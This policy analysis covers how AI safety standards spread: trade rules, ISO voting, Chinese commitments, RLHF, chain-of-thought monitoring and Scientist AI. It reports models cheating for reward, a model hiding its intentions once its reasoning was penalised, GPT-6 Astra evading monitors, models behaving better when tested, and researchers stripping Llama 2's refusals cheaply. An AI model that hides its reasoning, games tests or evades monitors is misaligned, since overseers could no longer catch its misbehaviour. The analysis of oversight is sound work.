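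The American fines are small for a frontier developer. If a month's delay would cost $100 million, a company would save money by paying a $1 million fine instead, unless it also fears lawsuits or bad publicity. Australia might impose larger fines, but a developer could avoid them by leaving a fairly small market. If we use the earlier invented profit of 10, leaving a country that brings in 2 percent of it would cost only 0.2, compared with 2 for a market that brings in 20 percent. Small countries can get more from developers by asking for tests that a larger market already requires, because a developer then gives up very little by staying.

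The growing number of different deadlines gives developers a reason to want a single rule, similar to the one illustrated by the boiler with 22 stamps. But the boiler laws shared a text that said how strong a boiler had to be. The American AI laws mostly require each company to write its own safety policy and follow it, so they have not made the policies alike.

### How an international standard gets written

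Countries can use international standards to make such rules alike. At ISO, a national standards body or a committee proposes a new standard. Work starts if the committee's members vote for it and several countries promise to send experts. A working group then writes a draft, which the committee comments on and revises until most objections are settled. Next, ISO's members have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. If it needs further technical changes, they vote again on a final text.

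Each country has one vote in the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whether or not it has any frontier developers. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 32 countries vote, eight can object without blocking the draft, but nine can stop it. A bloc of like-minded countries might therefore be able to veto a draft, though no single government can. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* says that the committee can't set its own agenda and has to wait for its members to propose something. ISO also charges for most of its standards, so the public often can't read the rules without paying.

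The process usually takes about three years. The resulting standard is voluntary, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires countries that regulate a product to base their rules on the relevant international standard if one exists, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate. A rule that follows the standard is much easier to defend against a complaint from another country. The requirement also applies to laws older than the standard, so a new standard can give trading partners grounds to challenge them.

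The agreement has several limits, as Cihon explains. It doesn't require a country to regulate anything. It covers products and the processes used to make them, and lawyers disagree about whether software accessed over the internet counts as a product. By 2015, governments had notified one another of about 25,000 measures and raised 473 concerns, but had brought only six disputes. The WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because it has too few judges.

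Trade law can also favour a weak standard. If ISO published a weak standard for testing frontier models, a country with a stricter one might have to explain why the ISO test was inadequate for its purposes. A government concerned about catastrophic risk could probably do so, but the need to justify stricter rules would give developers a reason to prefer the weaker text.

### The case for AI standards, seven years later

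In 2019 Cihon argued that AI developers should use these institutions instead of inventing new ones. He expected the standards to spread safer designs and practices and to build trust. A laboratory that publicly commits to a known procedure tells competitors something about its work without revealing its research. Countries that agreed on definitions and measurements could then reach harder agreements, as they had with nuclear test bans and the ozone layer.

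He also described how one country's rules can spread through companies. A multinational that has to meet a standard in one large market may find it cheaper to follow it everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby for similar laws elsewhere, so that local competitors bear the same cost. The chemical maker DuPont did this when it supported a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them. A frontier developer trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so the results of a test it runs for the EU also apply to the version it sells in Brazil. But the company can still limit safeguards to the places where they are legally required, or keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024.

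Cihon's main reservation was that markets don't reward standards for research itself and trade law doesn't cover them. He also noted that the leading AI laboratories were absent from the standards committees and urged them to join.

The committees have since produced useful documents, but slowly. In January 2019, Cihon listed two basic texts on AI concepts and machine learning as drafts, and they came out in mid-2022. The IEEE standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, which he singled out as important for long-term safety, took from 2017 to 2024. The joint ISO committee has also published guidance on managing risk and a certifiable management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 it added standards for assessing an AI system's impact and for the bodies that audit companies. None of these documents specifies which test result should stop a developer from training or releasing a frontier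 model.

European standards bodies have struggled too. The European Commission asked them to deliver detailed standards by April 2025 to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. They missed the deadline, and the EU later postponed the rules.

Cihon seems to have been right about the limit. Certificates spread where customers asked for them, and no international standard for frontier research appeared. But safety rules for developing frontier models did spread through company policies, the Seoul commitments and then the EU code. Experts drafted the code in about ten months, roughly a third of the time an ISO standard takes. It lacks the status that an ISO standard has in trade law, and most governments had no vote on it.

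*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes dividing the work among different groups of countries. Like-minded governments could agree fairly quickly on thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which depend on how much risk they will accept. A group that included both the United States and China would be better suited to incident response procedures. The full ISO membership would handle subjects that benefit from wide participation. This division seems sensible, but it leaves the most demanding standards to the group least likely to include every developer.

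### What Chinese developers have agreed to

Chinese developers are largely outside the Western agreements, but they have made commitments of their own. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before releasing them, to keep testing them afterwards, and to have people try to make them misbehave. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it didn't publish the results.

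There is also a Chinese template for a frontier safety policy. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for stronger precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. One red line is making it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Other developers may adopt the framework voluntarily.

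The Chinese government has more power over AI releases than California. Since August 2023, companies have had to register public AI services that could influence opinion, and pass a security assessment before launching them. The assessment mainly concerns content, including whether a service upholds "core socialist values". Official documents now also discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute reported that it had tested fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without training could get the models to produce a complete cyberattack.

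Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety policies, and they see a growing global convergence around such policies. The official texts are becoming more alike, but there is less evidence that developers' practices are. Z.ai still had no policy two years after promising one in Seoul, and outsiders can't check tests that companies keep secret. However, China already has the legal means to stop a release, so if its government decided to require tests for catastrophic risks, adoption there could be faster than in the United States.

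### Models whose safeguards users can remove

Chinese and American regulators face the same difficulty with open-weight models. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads it can undo that with further training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Carmakers similarly can't make people wear the seat belts they install, but unlike an unbelted driver, a person who removes a model's safeguards usually wants to put someone else at risk.

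Arab48 reports that the EU doesn't exempt the most capable models from its safety rules just because they are open. A law can therefore require a developer to test how dangerous a model would be with its safeguards removed, and to keep the parameters private if the model proves too dangerous. A standard for open-weight models can do the most before release.

Openness also has safety benefits. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model in ways a closed developer rarely permits, and they may find flaws the developer missed. Many open-weight models add little danger because they are well behind the frontier. The problem arises when an open-weight model is capable enough to do serious harm and its developer, or the developer's government, doesn't accept the threshold others use.

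### What one holdout does to the total risk

Suppose there are six frontier developers and that each has some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. If developer i has a risk of pᵢ, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₆)

Suppose also that a safety standard lowers a developer's annual risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. These invented numbers illustrate how much the last developer matters.

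| Developers that follow the standard | Chance of catastrophe in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | More than 99% |
| Five of six | 14% | 79% |
| All six | 6% | 45% |

Five adopters achieve about four fifths of the risk reduction possible in the first year, so a standard can be well worth having even if not everyone adopts it. But the holdout is then responsible for most of the remaining risk. Persuading it to join would lower the annual risk from 14 to 6 percent, while eliminating all risk from the other five would lower it only to 10 percent. Once most developers follow a standard, they may protect themselves better by helping the holdout, for example by giving it their safety methods for free, than by perfecting their own systems.

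Assuming that the developers' risks are independent makes more sense for an accident inside one company than for misuse. As with orders for dangerous DNA, people whom the five careful developers turn away can try the sixth. If that raised the sixth developer's risk from 10 to 40 percent, the total would be 43 percent, almost as high as if nobody had adopted the standard. Such an increase is most likely if the sixth developer's model is open-weight, since users don't need an account that the developer could close.

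The holdout might also gain on the others because they are slower. If that leads it to take more chances and its risk rises to 15 percent, the total becomes 19 percent instead of 14. An adopter could respond by abandoning the standard, as OpenAI's policy would allow in some circumstances, which would raise the total further.

Which models "all frontier systems" needs to include therefore depends on the danger. A standard that prevents a company's own model from escaping its control does some good with each company that adopts it. A standard against misuse may do little until every sufficiently capable model meets it, including models from companies that are no longer at the frontier. A model that is dangerous if misused remains so after a better one appears, and more companies can afford to build its equal as training gets cheaper. The number of developers that would have to follow such a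 standard is likely to grow, so a law or treaty that covered only today's leaders would leave out some companies that later build dangerous models.

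## Whether one safe design could be adopted in every frontier system

Most of the rules AI developers have accepted so far concern procedures, such as who tests a model and who is told about an accident. A company can follow all these rules and still design its model however it likes. Developers could also agree on a design, so that every frontier system had the same safety feature built or trained into it.

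Four questions help predict whether a design could spread that far:

- How much capability does it cost? For most designs this is the largest part of C in the adoption condition.
- Does it help sell the product? If so, the private gain P may be enough by itself.
- Can an outsider see whether a developer uses it? Nobody can penalise a developer for leaving out something they can't detect, so S is low for a hidden design.
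- Can developers share the details without giving away trade secrets? If not, rivals have to reinvent the design, and no committee can write it down.

The three-point seat belt did well on all of these except the second, and few Americans wore it until the law required them to. The compatibility benefit V(n) hardly matters for these designs. The Model Context Protocol connects products regardless of how the models work internally, so a developer gains little compatibility by designing its model the way rivals do.

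### Training on human preferences

One alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has already become almost universal. A language model first learns to continue text, which doesn't teach it to answer requests. In an example OpenAI published, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied with similar requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. RLHF corrects this by training the model on people's judgements of its answers.

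People compare several answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73 percent of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

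OpenAI tested the method on GPT-3 in 2022, using about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT did somewhat worse on standard language tests, but OpenAI reversed most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

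Later that year OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers all use some version of the method, often with AI systems replacing some of the human judges. They could adopt it without OpenAI's secrets because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had jointly published the basic technique in 2017. RLHF spread because it made products better. P exceeded C even for a developer that adopted it alone, so no developer had to wait for its rivals to adopt it too.

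But developers share only the technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each company writes its own instructions for the people who rate answers, and outsiders can't see which answers earned high scores. RLHF also rewards answers that people approve of, and those may not be true or safe. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models better at convincing hurried evaluators that wrong answers were right, without making the models more accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, partly as a result of the company giving more weight to their thumbs-up ratings in training.

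Paul Christiano, one of RLHF's inventors, now thinks current training could end in AI systems taking control from people. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that training for high scores produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He calls the available fixes "promising but partial". His argument covers training by reward in general, including rewards from automatic tests, but RLHF clearly doesn't solve the problem. This alignment method spread to every developer because it was useful, and developers could learn little from its success with customers about how it would work on much more capable models.

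### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Since 2024 the leading models have written notes to themselves, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model processes text through a fixed number of layers, perhaps 100, which isn't enough for a hard problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that the model therefore writes down an intermediate result and runs again on what it has written. Developers introduced these notes to make models more capable, but people or another AI model can also read them to look for plans to misbehave.

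OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than monitoring only its actions and answers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators also relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to find out why. So readable reasoning is useful to the developer itself, which wants to know when its own agents go wrong.

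Developers can also measure how well a system can be monitored. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the bad cases and clears 90 percent of the good ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the good ones.

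The closest thing to a shared norm is a request made in July 2025. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) asked developers to preserve the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. The group included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits. They acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The request included no limits or penalties.

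One practice that follows from it is not to grade the notes during training. OpenAI had tested what happens when the notes are graded, as The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes. The researchers had one model read the notes of a second, which sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on a programming task. When they penalised such thoughts, the second model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

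The practice takes little effort, but even a willing company can fail at it. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly reassuring, and the reviewer said it removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. Outsiders could not have discovered the error from the finished product, because developers of closed models usually show customers only a summary of that reasoning, if anything.

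### The decline OpenAI reported in September 2026

Earlier in 2026 OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests, mostly ones in which OpenAI had told it to. In other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. Astra therefore seems better behaved than its predecessor, but its notes are weaker evidence of that.

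Astra also depends less on its notes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without notes were 8.6 times those of the next best model. For example, if that model solved 20 percent of such tasks without notes, Astra would solve about 68 percent.

Part of the reason seems to be a new design called recurrent depth, or looping. Some layers pass their results back to earlier layers, so the model can do more processing before it writes anything. These results are long lists of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company had limited the looping, and that the number of processing steps before each word fragment was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

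The critics worried more about what other companies would do next. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several feared OpenAI had normalized the technique, so that others would copy it and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Pachocki, a co-author of the 2025 paper according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, said OpenAI still cared deeply about monitoring.

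Banning loops probably wouldn't be enough. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well models reason without notes, and how well they can control what the notes contain. Better basic training and some design changes improved reasoning without notes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the notes. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. If they are right, models' reasoning would become somewhat less readable even if every developer kept the older design.

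### Why each developer may give it up

The most obvious temptation to use looped models is to save money. Kahn reports that in some studies they matched ordinary models with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. A developer that spends $4 billion a year running its models would save $2 billion at the lower end of that range, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra saves. OpenAI has also found that a smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. But the smaller model then uses more computing power to answer, and customers wait longer.

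Hidden reasoning also protects trade secrets. Competitors can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and they learn more if they can see its reasoning. So a developer may benefit in two ways from making its model harder to read, while other people bear much of the risk from misbehaviour that goes unnoticed.

Adoption also depends on what developers believe about each other. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, suggests that Pachocki hurried to correct reports about Astra because a misunderstanding could have started "a race to the bottom on monitorability". A company that thinks its main rival has abandoned readable reasoning has less reason to keep its own, even if the rumour is wrong.

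A common standard could help with this, and some of its parts exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data from OpenAI's tests, and the code for scoring them, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so other developers can run the same measurement. A standard could set a minimum score and let each company decide how to reach it. This would reveal much less than a rule about the model's layers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, has asked Pachocki to lead work on such a standard, with proper technical specifications. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Altman and Brockman, who run OpenAI, called in November for common standards that would stop careful companies from losing out to faster ones.

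Writing a shared specification requires people at rival companies to discuss things their employers consider secret. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, were the first two names on the 2025 paper and had since joined the company. Balesni said the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments on readable reasoning, which meant talking to outsiders daily. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right, but other researchers may now be more careful about whom they talk to, which would make a shared specification harder to write.

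### Designs that need a different kind of system

Some researchers think developers should build a different kind of system instead of trying to make autonomous agents safe. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world and take no actions. One part would form theories that explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. The other would use all of these theories to answer questions and attach an estimate of uncertainty to each answer.

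An invented example shows how this could make an agent safer. Suppose an agent wants to change the software that runs a power grid. The Scientist AI considers three theories of how the grid works:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is right | Chance of serious harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The overall chance of harm is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.4 percent. A rule that blocked any action with more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm would stop the agent, even though the change is safe under the most likely theory.

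Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI idea, with about $30 million in initial funding, far less than a frontier developer spends on one model. None of the leading models in late 2026 is a Scientist AI, and as far as is publicly known, LawZero has not built one at their scale. It is uncertain whether ordinary training methods can produce a system that reports its honest estimates and nothing else. Someone could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

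Guaranteed safe AI, which Bengio, David Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and others described in 2024, aims for assurance closer to proof. It has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI will avoid them, ideally by proving it mathematically or at least by putting a limit on the probability of failure. The British government's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme on this approach.

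The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model and the specification. Engineers can describe fairly precisely what must never happen in a railway signalling system, but nobody can yet write down everything a general assistant must never cause, or model how millions of people will react to its advice. Proofs have also been slow to write. Verifying seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. AI systems that write proofs could make this much faster, but the world model could still be wrong. By late 2026 no developer had a general-purpose frontier model with such a guarantee.

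What a developer gives up by adopting either design depends on what the design replaces. Customers pay for agents that write software and carry out tasks, so a company that sold only a Scientist AI would lose much of its business. If the company used it as an extra check on existing agents instead, it would need more computing power, add some delay and wrongly block some actions. Developers already accept such drawbacks. OpenAI, for example, monitors all of its customers' use of Astra with outside tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Guaranteed safe AI could likewise start with narrow systems, such as software for a power grid, whose buyers would pay for a guarantee.

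### How many rivals each design needs

The table applies the adoption condition to each design, using invented numbers for five developers and assuming no penalty or compatibility benefit. A developer that adopts a design bears one cost even if all its rivals adopt it too, and an extra cost for each rival that doesn't.

| Design | Private gain | Cost if all adopt | Extra cost per rival that stays out | A developer adopts if |
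|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | 5 | 1 | 0 | It can do so alone |
| Readable reasoning | 2 | 1 | 1 | At least three rivals do |
| Scientist AI as a check on agents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | At least two rivals do |
| Scientist AI instead of agents | 1 | 4 | 2 | Never, without a penalty |
| Guaranteed safe AI for all uses | 1 | 6 | 2 | Never, without a penalty |

Unlike the other designs, readable reasoning is one that frontier developers started out with, so its tipping point is the number of developers that must drop it before the rest follow. If one of the five drops it, each of the others still has three rivals that keep it, so the cost of keeping it is 2, which the private gain just covers. If a second drops it, the cost rises to 3 and the rest drop it too. If looping improved so much that each rival using it added 2 to the others' cost instead of 1, one departure would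 be enough to make the rest follow.

The private gain could also shrink. If the notes reveal less with every generation of models, developers gain less from keeping them readable, and if the gain falls below 1, the norm fails even if nobody has left. Further training could counteract this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage that rewards a model for writing notes that are informative about its output. This improved monitoring in three test models whose notes had become harder to monitor, and helped somewhat in models without that problem. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

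A law or a court could also penalize unreadable reasoning. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that capability should not come at the expense of scrutiny. If a company had to show after an accident what its agent had been reasoning about, unreadable notes would become a legal risk.

Replacing agents altogether would require much larger penalties. With the numbers above, it would take a penalty of 3 to make a developer choose a Scientist AI over agents even if all its rivals had done so, and a penalty of 11 to make it go first. Voluntary agreement is very unlikely to produce penalties that large, so these designs will probably spread as additions to agents unless governments intervene or the designs become much cheaper.

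### The case against standardising now

A safeguard can be worth requiring before it is sufficient. Early seat belts were worth requiring even though they didn't make cars safe, and a monitor that catches half of an agent's serious misbehaviour is much better than none. Some people object to any common design because nobody knows one that is safe enough. RLHF has serious gaps, models' reasoning may not stay readable, and the alternatives don't exist at scale. An official standard could also lead politicians and customers to believe that someone had solved the problem. These are good reasons not to call any present design safe.

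A standard can also preserve a design after a better one appears, which economists call lock-in. American carmakers standardised on the sealed-beam headlight in 1940. Its bulb, reflector and lens formed one airtight unit, which protected the reflector from the tarnishing that affected older lamps. State rules, and later federal ones, required this design. European carmakers began using brighter halogen bulbs in the 1960s, but American rules didn't allow headlights with replaceable bulbs until 1983.

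The same could happen in AI within months. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that trains the model's notes directly. It avoids training against a monitor, the practice that taught OpenAI's model to hide its intentions. But a 2025 standard that banned all training on the notes would have forbidden this method. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, another commentary on LessWrong, predicts that within a year the notes will very probably no longer serve their current purpose. If so, a standard based entirely on them could soon give false reassurance.

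The usual remedy for lock-in is to specify a result, such as how much light a headlight must throw on the road, and let companies choose how to achieve it. This works less well for AI because some models can detect tests and may behave better during them than they usually do. An inspector therefore needs to know something about how the developer built the model as well as how it performed.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, suggest a way to combine the two. They work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn early safety cases for AI into fixed standards, because a safety case should change throughout a system's life. They also think AI developers rely too much on tests of the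 finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested.

Under this approach, a common standard would require every developer to explain in a safety case how its design prevents a particular danger, and to update the safety case when the design changes. A company that wanted to use looping would have to show how it would still detect misbehaviour. But a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what the company already wanted to do, so someone outside the company would have to be able to reject the safety case.

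If developers put off agreeing on a standard, they will still copy one another, and whichever design is cheapest to run will spread. A standard that expires after, say, two years seems a better way to avoid lock-in than having no standard, provided that someone is ready to revise it.

### Safety methods that developers leave unused

AI safety could improve considerably without any new design. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Their consensus, published in July, stated that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated sexual abuse images, they considered the science comparatively mature and blamed the remaining problem on weak safeguards and a lack of standards and adoption.

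One method the participants recommend is filtering a model's training text to remove material that would help someone build weapons. They consider careful filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release, because a model can't easily be made to recall what it never learned. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. It added less than 1 percent to the computing power used for training and didn't noticeably weaken the models in other subjects. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it later. The results also may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

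Filtering does well on two of the four questions. It appears to reduce capability only slightly, and developers could share the filters without revealing how they train their models. But no customer will pay more for a model because it contains less information about pathogens, and outsiders can't easily tell what a developer removed. P is therefore close to zero and S is low, so even a small disadvantage may be enough to stop a company from filtering. The Singapore participants likewise concluded that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them.
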